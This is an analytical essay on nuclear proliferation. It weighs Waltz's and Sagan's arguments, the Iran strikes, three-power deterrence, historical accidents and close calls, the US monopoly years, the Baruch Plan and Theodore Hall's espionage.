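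Waltz argued that Iran would not give a bomb to terrorists, since it could not control them and the Americans would probably trace the material. He also did not expect Iran's neighbours to rush to build their own, as they had not done so when Israel got the bomb in the 1960s. In an interview titled *The Upside of a Nuclear-Armed Iran* (Tobia, 2012), he said Saudi Arabia would not build a bomb because it was better off relying on the United States.

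Waltz was less convincing on whether the bomb would make Iran bolder. His essay cited India and Pakistan, which he said had kept the peace despite serious provocations, but he left out the war they fought at Kargil in 1999. The political scientist Colin Kahl debated the point with him in *Iran and the Bomb* (Kahl and Waltz, 2012). Kahl agreed that others could probably deter Iran from using a nuclear weapon or passing one on, but said that new nuclear states are often more reckless. Waltz replied that he would accept more low-level conflict in exchange for stability. That is a real concession, since he had just written that the bomb discourages aggressive behaviour, and people within range of Hezbollah's rockets might not accept the same trade-off.

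Events have supported his warning about stopping short of a bomb. Iran had enriched uranium close to weapons grade but had built no bomb when Israel and the United States attacked it in June 2025 and again in 2026. They would probably not have attacked if Iran had already had warheads, according to the CNA commentary *With its new leverage over the Strait of Hormuz, does Iran want*. It also describes an American attack on North Korea as extremely unlikely, because North Korea can hit Japan, South Korea and Guam with nuclear weapons.

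### The years before a force can survive

What happened to Iran also shows the weakest part of Waltz's case. A state needs time to go from no bombs to twenty hidden ones, and its enemies may attack before it has them.

Waltz divided this period into two stages. At first the country obviously has no weapon, so an attacker need not fear nuclear retaliation. But the country can rebuild, so the attacker must be ready to strike again or occupy it. Later the attacker cannot be sure that the country has no weapon, which makes attacking much riskier. He concluded that preventive attacks were unpromising at either stage. By his count there had been only one, the Israeli strike on Iraq in June 1981, and he thought it had only made Arab governments more determined and more secretive.

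He seems to have been right about how little such attacks achieve. The strikes on Iran delayed its nuclear programme but did not end it, according to Hindustan Times' *Iran nuclear program*. Iran has been sealing tunnels and moving equipment deeper underground, and inspectors have lost sight of about 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The attacks have also strengthened the Iranians who want a bomb. Ali Khamenei, the supreme leader whom the United States and Israel killed in February 2026, had issued a religious ruling against nuclear weapons. *Cornered and wounded, will Iran now go for a nuclear bomb?* (Salem and Gharagozlou, 2026) quotes one expert who calls that ruling dead. CNA reports that American intelligence believes his son and successor, Mojtaba, is far more interested in a weapon. Even before that war, in October 2025, the former defence minister Ali Shamkhani said he wished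 he had backed a bomb in the 1990s, according to the Israeli study *From Nuclear Threshold to Nuclear Weapons?* (INSS).

Waltz was less successful at predicting what governments would do. He expected the poor prospects of a preventive attack to deter them, but two governments attacked anyway, twice, and could do so again. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Iran nuclear monitor* considers it nearly impossible for Iran to move towards a weapon undetected, and expects the Americans and Israelis to bomb it first if it tries. Iran could make a crude device from the uranium it has, but the device would be far too big for a missile. Fitting a proper warhead to a missile could take several months to a year. During that time, Iran's weapon would be alarming enough to provoke an attack, but Iran would have almost no means of using it to retaliate.

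The United States could protect an ally during these years, as advocates of a Japanese bomb expect it to protect Japan. Iran has no such protector. The years are therefore most dangerous for opponents of the existing nuclear powers, and those opponents are the states whose weapons Waltz's argument favours. Some still get through, as North Korea did, probably helped by the artillery it had within range of Seoul. Iran's control over shipping through the Strait of Hormuz may give it similar protection, and CNA calls that control a fairly effective economic deterrent. Even if Waltz is right that a Middle East with twenty hidden Iranian warheads would be calmer than today's, it would still be a bad idea to start a war on the way there.

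### Leaders who misjudge

Waltz thought it was enough for leaders to dislike catastrophic risks, even if they were not especially rational. He looked for evidence among rulers whom few people would call sensible. He noted that Idi Amin of Uganda stopped goading Britain when it looked as if British troops might come. Muammar Gaddafi of Libya let other Arab leaders mediate after Libyan and Egyptian forces exchanged raids in 1977.

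In the 2012 essay he added that Iran had threatened to close the Strait of Hormuz but had not tried to. That example is weaker now that Iran has shown it can control traffic there. But Iran did so in a war in which its enemies had killed its leader, when it had much less to gain by holding back. This fits his general view that the sensible course is never to make a dangerous country desperate.

Waltz also said that nuclear weapons make miscalculation difficult. This is true of estimates of damage, where a large error changes little, but not of estimates of the chance that a first strike will work. Suppose the real chance is 0.5 but a leader's generals persuade him that it is 0.9. He will think that any gain above 12 justifies an attack, when the true threshold is 102. If he stands to gain 50, he will attack and, on average, end up 26 worse off. Waltz replied that no military adviser can promise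 complete success when a slight error could cost a city, and the commanders in 1962 did refuse to promise it. Advisers to a dictator who punishes bad news might not be as frank.

Adolf Hitler is the hardest case for this view. Waltz argued that Hitler's gambles from 1936 to 1939 were realistic and that the prospect of sudden mass death in Germany would almost surely have stopped him. He admitted that it is easy to imagine Hitler firing all his nuclear weapons in 1945, but he thought two things would have made this less likely. A ruler loses authority when defeat is certain, and nobody seems to have obeyed when Hitler apparently ordered gas warfare that year. More importantly, no enemy would have pushed a nuclear-armed Germany so far, because nobody can demand unconditional surrender from a nuclear state.

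An unpleasant consequence of this second reply is that a nuclear-armed conqueror whom nobody dares to defeat stays in power, and he may keep his camps and whatever he took before anyone could stop him.

Waltz's strongest evidence was historical. In 2007 he said it was 100 per cent true that no country with nuclear weapons had suffered an attack that threatened its manifestly vital interests. This claim depends heavily on the word "manifestly". In the 2026 war Iran struck Israeli towns near a nuclear research centre and injured more than 100 people, Hindustan Times reports. Waltz could say that Israel's survival was never in doubt, but each such exception narrows the protection that nuclear weapons can be said to offer.

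The absence of nuclear war since 1949 is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Even if the risk had been 1 per cent every year, the world would have had a 46 per cent chance of reaching 2026 without one. Michael Krepon, an arms control specialist, called the debate an unfair fight in Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009), because Waltz has to be right every time and Sagan only once.

### Three rivals at once

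Most of the theory describes two opponents, but the United States now has to deter both Russia and China, and each of them has to think about the other two. American officials expect China to have about 1,000 operational warheads by 2030 and perhaps 1,500 by 2035, up from roughly 200 in 2020, according to the Atlantic Council's *Deterrence in a two-peer world requires prudence*. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026.

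Waltz attributed the long peace after 1945 both to nuclear weapons and to there being only two great powers. Each power knew its enemy and could compare their strength without guessing what a coalition would do. With three or more great powers, he wrote, alliances shift and nobody can be sure who threatens whom. He did not expect nuclear weapons to create a third great power, because he thought no other state would match the superpowers for a long time. China now comes close enough to matching them to put the two-power part of his explanation in doubt.

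The practical worry is that Russia and China could attack together, or that one could exploit a war between the United States and the other. A second Atlantic Council brief, *Why US strategic nuclear forces must expand after New START*, recommends a larger American force for this reason, with about 2,400 deployed warheads. The first brief recommends modernising the arsenal without counterproductive growth and pursuing arms control now.

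Three-sided competition can be hard to settle if each state wants as many warheads as its two rivals combined. If the United States has as many as Russia and China together, Russia can equal the United States and China together only if China has none. So no agreement could satisfy even two of the three unless the third had no warheads. But if each wants only 200 warheads that would survive any attack, all three can have them.

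Waltz's reply follows from the second way of counting. A force meant to punish an attacker need not match anyone else's. In 1981 he cited an estimate that the United States would have about 6,400 warheads left after the worst Soviet attack then in prospect. Since 1,000 submarine warheads could destroy three-quarters of Soviet industrial targets, plenty would remain to deter China. He also thought extra opponents made an attacker more careful. Soviet leaders planning a move in Europe had to worry about Britain, France and China as well as the United States, and these worries, he wrote, "complicate calculations and strengthen deterrence".

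This seems at odds with his claim that uncertainty among several great powers causes wars. He would say that leaders who are unsure who would win may be tempted to fight, but leaders who are unsure whether their country would survive should not be. This distinction holds as long as all three forces can survive a first strike, including a joint one. If they cannot, each state has two possible attackers to fear in a crisis, and waiting to strike becomes riskier.

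The reply also assumes that governments want nuclear weapons only for retaliation. The first Atlantic Council brief explains that American strategy has long included weapons aimed at the enemy's nuclear forces, to limit the damage if deterrence fails. Unlike a retaliatory force, these weapons must keep pace with the number of targets, and China has built hundreds of new missile silos. Anything the United States adds in response will also threaten Russia. Waltz described an earlier chain of this kind, in which the Soviet Union justified many of its medium-range missiles by pointing to China, the missiles frightened Western Europe, and NATO planned new missiles of its own, which worried Moscow. He blamed such races on the superpowers' choice of strategy and thought they could choose differently. They have not done so in the 45 years since, although both now have far fewer warheads.

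Kang writes in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control* that China will not accept limits until the United States and Russia make deep cuts. But at the November 2026 summit, Xi proposed regular high-level exchanges and a way for the three powers to communicate in a crisis. That would help them identify an attacker, which is hardly a problem between two rivals. If a missile comes from an unknown submarine, a country with one nuclear enemy can guess who fired it, while a country with two might retaliate against the wrong one.

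## The case that every additional holder adds danger

People who oppose every new nuclear state worry about mistakes, such as retaliating against the wrong enemy, at least as much as about aggression. They think the number of states with the weapons, and how well each one looks after them, matters more than whose side a state is on. A friendly government can also misread a radar screen, lose a warhead or let a reckless officer run a missile base.

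An ally can also become a worse custodian without changing sides. South Korea hosted an international summit for democracy in 2024. By the start of 2025 its parliament had impeached the president, and it was unclear who controlled the armed forces. The Federation of American Scientists argues that the crisis would have been far more dangerous if Seoul had had nuclear weapons. It also counts five nuclear states, including the United States and France, that have helped another country get the bomb, knowingly or not.

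### Sagan's argument about organisations

Scott Sagan developed the fullest theory of this position in *More Will Be Worse*, his half of a book-length debate with Kenneth Waltz. He argues that nuclear weapons are handled by large military organisations rather than by leaders themselves. These organisations follow routines, notice mainly what past experience has taught them to look for, and contain units with their own interests. He does not assume that new nuclear states will have mad or stupid leaders. He thought Waltz had confused what rational states should do with what real states will do.

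Sagan expected military organisations to press for attacks on rivals that are still arming, to leave their own forces vulnerable to a first strike, and to fail to prevent accidental or unauthorised use of their weapons.

Sagan argues that officers are more open than civilians to attacking early, because they are more inclined to think that war is coming anyway and they leave its aftermath to politicians. His most striking example is an Indian exercise in the winter of 1986–87, which involved about 250,000 troops near the Pakistani border and led to a crisis. *The Perils of Proliferation in South Asia* (Sagan, 2001) argues that the Indian army chief, Krishnaswami Sundarji, wanted to provoke Pakistan into giving him an excuse to destroy its nuclear programme. A general who served under Sundarji later wrote that the prime minister had not known of the plan. The usual explanation of the crisis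 is that Pakistan misread a clumsy exercise.

The evidence for Sundarji's motive is not conclusive, because it comes largely from other officers' recollections. If Sagan is right, the case is worrying because Indian civilians control their army unusually tightly. But civilians also prevented the attack. When Sundarji argued for it at a meeting with the prime minister, a defence ministry adviser said there was too much to lose, and the adviser's view prevailed.

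Waltz had said that arsenals could survive an attack because warheads are easy to hide. Sagan replied that organisations give away their hiding places by habit. The Soviet navy ran a communications cable through the Sea of Okhotsk to a base for missile submarines, which are supposed to be the hardest nuclear forces to find. It left many messages unencrypted and put up a sign on the beach telling fishermen not to anchor near the cable. American submariners found the cable, tapped it and learned the submarines' patrol plans. Pakistani road crews later gave away the locations of missile garages by building the wide curves that long missiles need, as Soviet crews had done before them.

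For accidents, Sagan drew on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody can fully foresee and where events move too quickly for anyone to step in. Adding safety devices can make the interactions even harder to foresee. For example, the United States built a radar station at Thule in Greenland to warn of Soviet missiles, and the air force kept a B-52 bomber circling above it. If the radar link went dead, the crew could see whether the Soviets had attacked or the equipment had failed. But the bomber carried thermonuclear weapons, and nobody in charge seems to have imagined that it might crash and set one off, which would have looked like a Soviet attack on the station.

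Sagan expected new nuclear states to have more accidents than the old ones, for five reasons:

- Poorer states build cruder weapons. UN inspectors thought one Iraqi design might go off if it fell off a desk.
- Secret programmes escape public criticism and often cannot test their safety features.
- New rivals tend to be neighbours, so they have only minutes to check a warning.
- Leaders who fear that an enemy will kill them first may let junior commanders fire without further orders. Saddam Hussein did this with chemical and biological weapons in the Gulf War of 1991.
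- Political unrest can lead to fighting at a weapons base, sabotage or rushed tests. During the Cultural Revolution, a Chinese marshal sent a missile with a live nuclear warhead 800 kilometres across China.

The list fits some possible holders much better than others. Germany and Japan could afford good safety devices, and civilians firmly control their armed forces. But South Korea would have very little time to check a warning of an attack from the North, even with modern equipment.

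### Waltz's answer

Waltz replied that a government has every incentive to look after its weapons, because it could suffer retaliation if one of them hit another country by accident. The first nuclear states kept control of crude early arsenals even when relations among them were at their worst, so he saw no reason to expect newcomers to do worse. He thought soldiers were often more cautious than civilians, since they dislike uncertainty and nobody knows what a nuclear battlefield would look like. He also questioned whether factions in a civil war would have anyone to aim nuclear weapons at.

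Small arsenals are also simpler to run. Sagan accepts that the Indian and Pakistani forces are smaller and less complex than the superpowers' were, which should make them safer according to Perrow's theory. But his question about civil wars is weaker, because it concerns deliberate use rather than accidents such as a fire at a weapons store.

*Waltzing to Armageddon?*, a review of the book in The National Interest, objects that if Sagan's only complaint is that states manage nuclear weapons badly, he seems to concede that well-managed weapons would keep the peace. Sagan could answer that no large organisation manages them well enough, and that outsiders can do little to help. He wrote that efforts to strengthen civilian control tend to work best where it is already strong. Safer weapons can also tempt a government to keep more of them ready to fire.

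The two returned to the subject in 2010. In *Waltz Responds*, Waltz found it odd that Americans who once feared the strong Soviet Union now feared "puny new nuclear states". He did not discuss organisations. A weak state's warheads could still destroy a city by accident, even if the state is less likely to conquer anyone.

### Close calls in 1962 and 1983

Many of the best-known near-accidents happened during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States confronted the Soviet Union for installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. Sagan describes three on the American side.

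Vandenberg Air Force Base in California had ten missiles for testing. When the Cuban missile crisis began, the air force put nuclear warheads on nine of them. On 26 October it launched the tenth over the Pacific because the test was already scheduled. Nobody had considered that Soviet intelligence might know about the warheads and mistake the test for the start of an attack.

At Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, officers rigged their missiles so they could launch them on their own authority. An investigation followed the crisis, but someone altered the evidence, and higher authorities never learned what the officers had done.

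On 28 October, the operators of an emergency radar facing Cuba reported that a missile was about to hit Tampa, Florida. A technician had loaded a training tape of a simulated attack into the live system. The air defence command discovered the mistake only after no explosion occurred in Tampa. According to Sagan, the military did not change the relevant procedures after any of the three incidents.

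The most famous Soviet false alarm came on 26 September 1983, a few weeks after a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner. The satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, doubted that the Americans would start a nuclear war with so few, and he told his superiors that the alarm was false. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for launches.

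### Deterrence or luck

*Too Close for Comfort*, from the London think tank Chatham House, concludes that the world has been lucky. It found that individuals had several times prevented disaster, often by disobeying protocol. If safety depended on who was on duty, each additional arsenal would add occasions when the person on duty might fail to prevent a disaster.

Tertrais (2017) reaches the opposite conclusion in *“On the brink”—really?*. He examined 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents, and found that the people in charge had been careful, with rare exceptions, and that none of the incidents had come very close to war. Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, notes that eight more states have built the bomb since 1945, yet nobody has used one since August of that year, despite many crises and some wars involving nuclear states.

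The Petrov incident fits either reading. A different officer might have reported the false alarm as a real attack, leaving Soviet leaders only minutes to respond. But everyone in that chain of command knew the consequences of a mistake, and his superiors would still have had to decide to fire. *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, argues more generally that decisions, rather than accidents, cause wars. Fear of retaliation can therefore help prevent an accidental war as well as a planned one.

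That fear works best on people who can wait without losing their ability to retaliate. American commanders could wait to see whether Tampa exploded because one missile could not destroy that ability. A country with twenty warheads and an enemy only a few minutes' flight away might not dare to wait. The close calls are therefore more reassuring about the old nuclear states than about most new ones.

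The absence of nuclear war does not settle the matter by itself. Even if each of Tertrais's 12 technical incidents had carried a 5 per cent chance of nuclear war, the world would more likely than not have avoided one in all twelve. The political scientist Andrew Bennett adds that the known cases are a minimum, since governments keep others secret. But any secret cases also ended without nuclear war, so counting them would add recoveries as well as errors.

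The Cuban missile crisis also shows that deterrence can restrain leaders without stopping them from risking war. Waltz thought American leaders ruled out an attack on the island because a few Soviet missiles might survive it. The National Interest's reviewer replies that these leaders entered the crisis knowing it could lead to general war. He thinks that without a settlement they would probably have invaded at the end of October, even though they believed some of the missiles would be ready to fire by then.

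### What each new holder adds

A simple calculation shows why small risks worry this camp. Suppose that each nuclear state has a 0.1 per cent chance per year of a catastrophic accident or unauthorised use, and that these chances are independent. The figure is invented, and nobody knows the real one. With n holders, the chance of at least one such event in 50 years is

1 − 0.999^(50n)

| Nuclear states | Chance of at least one catastrophe in 50 years (illustration) |
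|---|---|
| 9 | 36% |
| 10 | 39% |
| 12 | 45% |

Most of the danger in this example comes from the nine states that already have the weapons. Each newcomer adds about three percentage points.

The risks are not equal across states. The United States has thousands of warheads and long experience, while a new nuclear state would have few warheads and little experience. If three newcomers each had an annual risk of 0.2 per cent, the total for twelve states would be 53 per cent. If they were very careful and each had a risk of 0.02 per cent, it would be 38 per cent. Much therefore depends on who the newcomers are, as Graefrath and Raymond argue when they recommend Canada, Germany and Japan.

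It is also doubtful that each arsenal's risk is independent of the others. One country's alert can put its rival on alert, so a new arsenal may raise the risk in countries that already had one. But if accidents tend to happen in the same crises, more 50-year periods will pass without an accident, though the periods with accidents will be worse. States can also learn from each other's mistakes when they hear about them.

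The biggest omission is any war that the new weapons might prevent. Suppose that with nine nuclear states there is also a separate 20 per cent chance of a great-power war within 50 years, and that such a war would be as bad as the accidents in the table. Three new arsenals would have to cut that chance to about 7 per cent to leave the overall risk of catastrophe unchanged. If the chance of war were only 10 per cent, even eliminating it would not be enough. But a great-power war could be much worse than one accidental explosion, and in that case a smaller reduction would justify the added risk. Supporters of new arsenals have to show that the weapons would reduce the danger of war by enough to offset the added risk of accidents, which this calculation cannot establish.

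### More allies, more crises

Toby Dalton of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, applied this view to US allies in The Washington Quarterly in March 2026. Like William Foster in 1965, he doubts that the United States could stay out of its allies' nuclear crises. He writes that if a nuclear-armed Japan fought China over disputed territory, Japan would still expect American help. China would expect the United States to provide it, and would plan strikes on US forces in the region whether or not they had joined the fighting.

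Dalton thinks nuclear weapons could also make allies bolder. He cites President Yoon Suk-yeol of South Korea, who in 2024 sent drones over Pyongyang to provoke a military response that would let him declare martial law. The drone flights could have started a war involving the American troops in South Korea, and Dalton thinks they would have been more dangerous if Seoul had been nuclear-armed.

Dalton also points to the Suez crisis of 1956, when Britain, France and Israel invaded Egypt against American wishes and the Soviet Union made a nuclear threat. He takes it as a warning that the United States would have less control over events while remaining exposed to their consequences. But Britain already had nuclear weapons in 1956, and American economic pressure still forced it to withdraw, so the case also shows that a protector can restrain a nuclear-armed ally.

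His argument about time is stronger. Allies close to the enemy would have only minutes to decide whether to fire, and they would be tempted to fire before they lost their weapons. They might authorise commanders in advance to launch, which would make accidental and unauthorised use more likely. Their enemies would face the same pressure and might adopt launch on warning, the policy of firing as soon as sensors report an attack. A false alarm like Petrov's would be much more dangerous under that policy.

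Dalton also expects rivals to build more weapons in response. North Korea would fear a joint strike to disarm it and try to offset the new arsenals, while China would probably add nuclear forces for use within the region. The United States would then probably enlarge its own forces, so arming allies might not save it money. But it is hard to know how much of this build-up would be a response, because China has been expanding its arsenal for years and no American ally has acquired the bomb in that time.

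Jonathan Granoff and Steven Hendrix add in Foreign Policy In Focus that if several allied governments had nuclear weapons, enemies could exploit confusion among them. Supporters of allied arsenals see much the same confusion as a benefit. Both can be right, because doubt about whether an ally would retaliate may discourage an attack, while doubt about whether that ally is about to fire makes a crisis harder to calm.

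### The reply from both other camps

Goodwill between allies and fear between rivals do not prevent accidents such as a training tape running on a live radar system. Fear can add to the danger, because a government that expects a first strike wants to be able to fire quickly, which leaves less time to discover that an alarm is false. Opponents of every new holder therefore reject both a Japanese bomb and an Iranian one.

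Both of the other camps reply that an ally without the bomb has to rely on an American promise it may no longer believe. Waltz wrote in 2010 that once a country thinks its security depends on nuclear weapons, stopping it from getting them becomes almost impossible.

Dalton concedes much of this. He writes that many American allies no longer see the United States as a reliable protector. Washington used to stop their weapons programmes by threatening to withdraw its protection, but that threat is weaker now that allies already half expect it to leave. He replies that they should compare an unreliable protector with none, since the Americans might well withdraw once an ally could defend itself. Defence without the United States would also be expensive. NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, told Europeans in January 2026 that it would take 10 per cent of GDP rather than 5.

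Dalton prefers an explicit bargain in which allies stay non-nuclear in return for American protection and economic cooperation. He admits that this may sound naive or like a rehash of old policy. The bargain would work only if allies trusted the United States to keep its side, and their doubts about that are a large part of why they are discussing the bomb. A Polish government could accept everything Sagan says about accidents and still want nuclear weapons, because it would share the risk of an accident with many other countries but might have to face a Russian invasion alone.

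## What happened when only one side had nuclear weapons

The United States was the only nuclear power from July 1945 until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. Those four years involved one president and one main opponent, so they are weak evidence for general rules. But they are the only time a government has had nuclear weapons and known that nobody could retaliate with their own.

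In April 1945, before the first nuclear test, the American secretary of war, Henry Stimson, told Harry Truman that the United States almost certainly could not keep its advantage indefinitely. He expected that no other nation could catch up for some years (Stimson, 1945, *Memorandum discussed with the President*).

### How few bombs there were

Two counts of the early American stockpile differ a good deal:

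| Year | Department of Energy | NRDC |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |

The lower figures come from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*, and the higher ones from the *Table of US Nuclear Warheads* by NRDC, an American environmental group. The department had the government's own records, so its figures are probably more accurate.

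Even these bombs were hard to use. According to *Tempting Fate* (Avey, 2019), a study of why non-nuclear states confront nuclear ones, only 30 to 35 bombers could carry them until mid-1948, and those bombers needed foreign bases to reach Soviet targets. A crew of 39 took nearly two days to assemble one bomb, and all the crews together could prepare only two per day, so preparing fifty would have taken 25 days. When General Curtis LeMay took over the bomber force in late 1948, he ordered a simulated attack. No crew hit its target, and about half the simulated bombs missed by more than 3 kilometres.

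The Soviet Union could also retaliate with its army. In 1948 American planners thought that army could overrun continental Europe in about six months, or two by some estimates. They planned to retreat from most of the continent, bomb Soviet industry and return later with a much larger army. They did not expect nuclear weapons alone to win the war. So although the United States had no nuclear retaliation to fear, starting a war would have put friendly countries such as France and Belgium under Soviet occupation.

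### What the monopoly achieved

Truman did not attack the Soviet Union, and he kept the atomic bombs out of military custody in peacetime. In September 1948 he approved a policy requiring the country to be ready to use them in a war. He told his defence secretary that he prayed he would never have to decide to use them, but that he would if necessary.

The diplomatic gains were modest. Soviet leaders withdrew their troops from Iran in 1946, dropped their demand for control of the Turkish Straits and accepted that they would have no occupation zone in Japan. The bomb may have contributed to this caution, but Soviet leaders also had other reasons to avoid a new war, since their country had just lost more than 20 million people. The monopoly may even have hurt negotiations. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, took a hard line at a conference in September 1945 to show that nuclear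 weapons would not intimidate his government. Avey agrees with the historian David Holloway that the monopoly probably made Soviet leaders more careful about using force and less willing to compromise.

The Soviet Union challenged the United States directly in June 1948 by cutting the land and water routes from western Germany to the American, British and French sectors of Berlin. Joseph Stalin wanted to stop the Western powers from creating a West German state. If he had waited for his own bomb, which was about a year away, the new state would already have existed.

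The blockade was surprisingly mild. Soviet forces mostly left the air routes open and did not jam Western radar. Soviet officials at the Berlin air safety centre kept helping to manage the flights that supplied the city. The Soviets also let food and coal reach the western sectors from the surrounding Soviet zone. After the airlift succeeded, Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949 without getting what he wanted.

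Avey thinks fear of an American nuclear attack helps explain this restraint, though he concedes there is little direct evidence that Soviet leaders discussed the danger when making decisions about Berlin. The Americans sent B-29 bombers to Britain during the crisis, but these could not carry nuclear weapons, and Moscow probably knew this. So the monopoly did not prevent the Soviet challenge, but it may have helped keep it small.

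### Bohr's proposal and the Baruch Plan

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr wanted to avoid this contest. He learned of the bomb project in 1943, after escaping from occupied Denmark, and put his case to President Franklin Roosevelt the following summer. Bohr's *Open Letter to the United Nations* (1950) includes much of what he had written.

He thought "a perpetual menace to human security" might outweigh any temporary advantage, because bombs would become easier to make until any large industrial country could build them. Preventing a secret race would require countries to open their factories and military preparations to each other, and none would agree without a guarantee of common security. But he thought inspection could work, because making the nuclear material took large and unusual plants. He wanted the Americans and British to approach Moscow before they had finished the bomb. He warned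 that the offer would look like coercion if they waited until the bomb existed and others were building their own.

Roosevelt and the British prime minister, Winston Churchill, turned him down in September 1944. In their *Aide-Mémoire of Conversation Between the President and the Prime Minister* (1944), they rejected the idea of telling the world about the project in order to bring it under international control. A fuller text of the agreement, *The Roosevelt-Churchill “Tube Alloys” Deal*, includes a call for enquiries into Bohr's activities.

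Nobody can know whether Stalin would have accepted such an offer. He already had spies in the project, and in 1942 he reportedly called some of his scientists politically naive for suggesting that he ask Roosevelt about it. He might have taken an early approach as a trick. Still, the Americans would have given up little by trying, since they could have told him that the project existed without telling him how to build a bomb.

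Later events fit Bohr's warning about timing. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations under which an international authority would control dangerous nuclear work. His version added automatic punishment for violators, and the United States would destroy its stockpile only once the authority could ensure that no other state could build a bomb (Carnegie Endowment, 2005). The Soviet government wanted a ban on the bomb first, according to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the weapon's development.

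Each side asked the other to take the larger risk. The American sequence would have required Soviet leaders to admit inspectors and stop their programme while the Americans still had bombs. Soviet leaders wanted the Americans to give up their bombs first, without knowing what was going on in Soviet laboratories. The American monopoly made this dispute harder to resolve because only one side had weapons to give up.

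Baruch's manner did not help his plan. Time's *Atomic Age The Inflexibles* describes him treating the slightest suggested change as an outrage, demanding a Soviet answer within three days and refusing to let any country veto punishments. Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, reported that the UN's atomic energy commission adopted the plan by ten votes to none at the end of December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the plan also needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, as the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* points out. By early 1947 the plan had failed, and both governments were continuing their bomb programmes. A more flexible negotiator might have made more progress but probably would not have secured an agreement, since Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb soon after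 Hiroshima and showed no sign of wanting to stop it.

### Russell and the case for an ultimatum

Some people thought the Americans should use their lead before it disappeared. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, better known for his later campaigns against nuclear weapons, argued in 1946 that the West should press the Soviet Union to accept international control even at the risk of war. He expected Moscow to give way. In a 1959 BBC interview he confirmed that he had favoured threatening war and would have been prepared to carry out the threat. Churchill, then out of office, privately told the American ambassador in April 1948 that the West should threaten to destroy Soviet cities unless Soviet forces left Berlin and eastern Germany.

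Their reasoning is easy to set out. Let W be the cost of a war now, L the cost of a war after the rival has its own bombs, and r the chance that such a war comes. War now is the lesser evil if

W < r × L

With W at 30 and L at 100, to justify starting a war now a government would have to think a later war more than 30 per cent likely. If an ultimatum has a 60 per cent chance of working without a fight, its expected harm is only 0.4 × 30 = 12, so anything above a 12 per cent chance of a later war would justify it. Reasoning like this, a humane man like Russell could persuade himself to threaten war.

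But he had no good way to estimate r, and 77 years have passed without the war he feared. That may be partly luck, but it doesn't support a high estimate. The advocates also tended to underrate W, because the small stockpile could not have kept the Soviet army out of Western Europe. An ultimatum would not have settled the matter permanently either. Somebody would have had to inspect the Soviet Union for decades and be ready to threaten it again, along with every other country that later tried to build a bomb.

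Truman's government never adopted such a policy, but Soviet leaders had reason to worry. In 1948 the Soviet embassy protested after Newsweek published remarks by the American general George Kenney about a plan to bomb Moscow, Leningrad and other cities. Avey quotes Stalin as saying that if the Soviet test had come a year or eighteen months later, the Americans might have tested the bomb on his country.

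### Theodore Hall

Hall was a young American physicist at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb. In October 1944, while on holiday in New York, he contacted Soviet intelligence. He passed on the basic science of the implosion bomb, the type that destroyed Nagasaki, and later information about plutonium and early work on the hydrogen bomb, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Theodore Hall*. The FBI questioned him in 1951, but prosecutors never charged him.

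In 1997 Theodore Hall explained himself in a written statement that did not admit to any specific act of espionage. He wrote that in 1944 he "was worried about the dangers of an American monopoly of atomic weapons" if a depression followed the war. The Los Angeles Times' *Spy Suspect Says He Feared Nuke ‘Monopoly’ in 1944* reports that he said he had planned only a brief meeting, to tell the Soviets that the atomic bomb project existed.

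The depression Hall feared never came, but his worry was reasonable. Germany had turned to the Nazis during the last depression, and a trustworthy government can become untrustworthy while it has the only bombs in the world. Some people now have a similar fear about a monopoly of powerful AI. But Hall, at 19, made an irreversible decision on behalf of everybody else. Bohr wanted governments to exchange information for inspection and common security, whereas Hall gave the information to one of the most brutal governments on earth and got nothing in return.

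The claim that he prevented an American nuclear attack is much larger. His information must have brought the Soviet bomb forward by a useful amount, although Klaus Fuchs, another spy at Los Alamos, was passing on much of the same material. Truman must also have been going to attack in the extra months, although he had not done so during four years of monopoly. Stalin's remark about a late bomb is evidence of what Stalin feared, but little evidence of what Truman intended. One can just as easily argue that the spying did harm, though neither claim can be proved. Stalin approved North Korea's invasion of the South within a year of the first Soviet test, so an earlier Soviet bomb may have helped cause a war that killed millions.

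### Why non-nuclear states fight nuclear ones

After 1949 no country had a worldwide monopoly on nuclear weapons, but in many disputes only one side had them. Avey cites a standard list of wars in which non-nuclear states fought nuclear ones sixteen times between 1945 and 2010. In nineteen other wars in that period, neither side had nuclear weapons.

Avey explains this by the consequences a nuclear attack would have for the attacker. It might destroy the thing the war is about, kill friends and neutrals, turn other governments against the attacker, bring new countries into the war or lead more of them to build nuclear weapons. A nuclear state will accept those consequences only if it is in serious danger. Its opponent therefore guesses how far it can go without provoking a nuclear attack and tries to stay within that limit, by fighting for a small objective or finding a powerful ally. When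 China sent troops against the Americans in Korea in 1950, it first sought Soviet support, trained its soldiers to face nuclear attack and moved some of its industry.

One consequence is rather unexpected. A state with a strong army has to be more careful than a state with a weak one, because it could do enough damage to make nuclear weapons worth using. The Soviet Union in 1948 was strong, so it kept the blockade mild and never let it become a war. The wars that do happen should mostly pit a nuclear state against a much weaker opponent, and Avey's figures broadly fit:

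| War | Nuclear state | Non-nuclear opponent | Ratio of GDP per head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korea, 1950 | United States | China | 20.6 |
| Suez, 1956 | Britain | Egypt | 16.8 |
| October War, 1973 | Israel | Egypt | 11.9 |
| China–Vietnam, 1979 | China | Vietnam | 1.3 |
| Falklands, 1982 | Britain | Argentina | 5.0 |
| Gulf War, 1991 | United States | Iraq | 17.9 |

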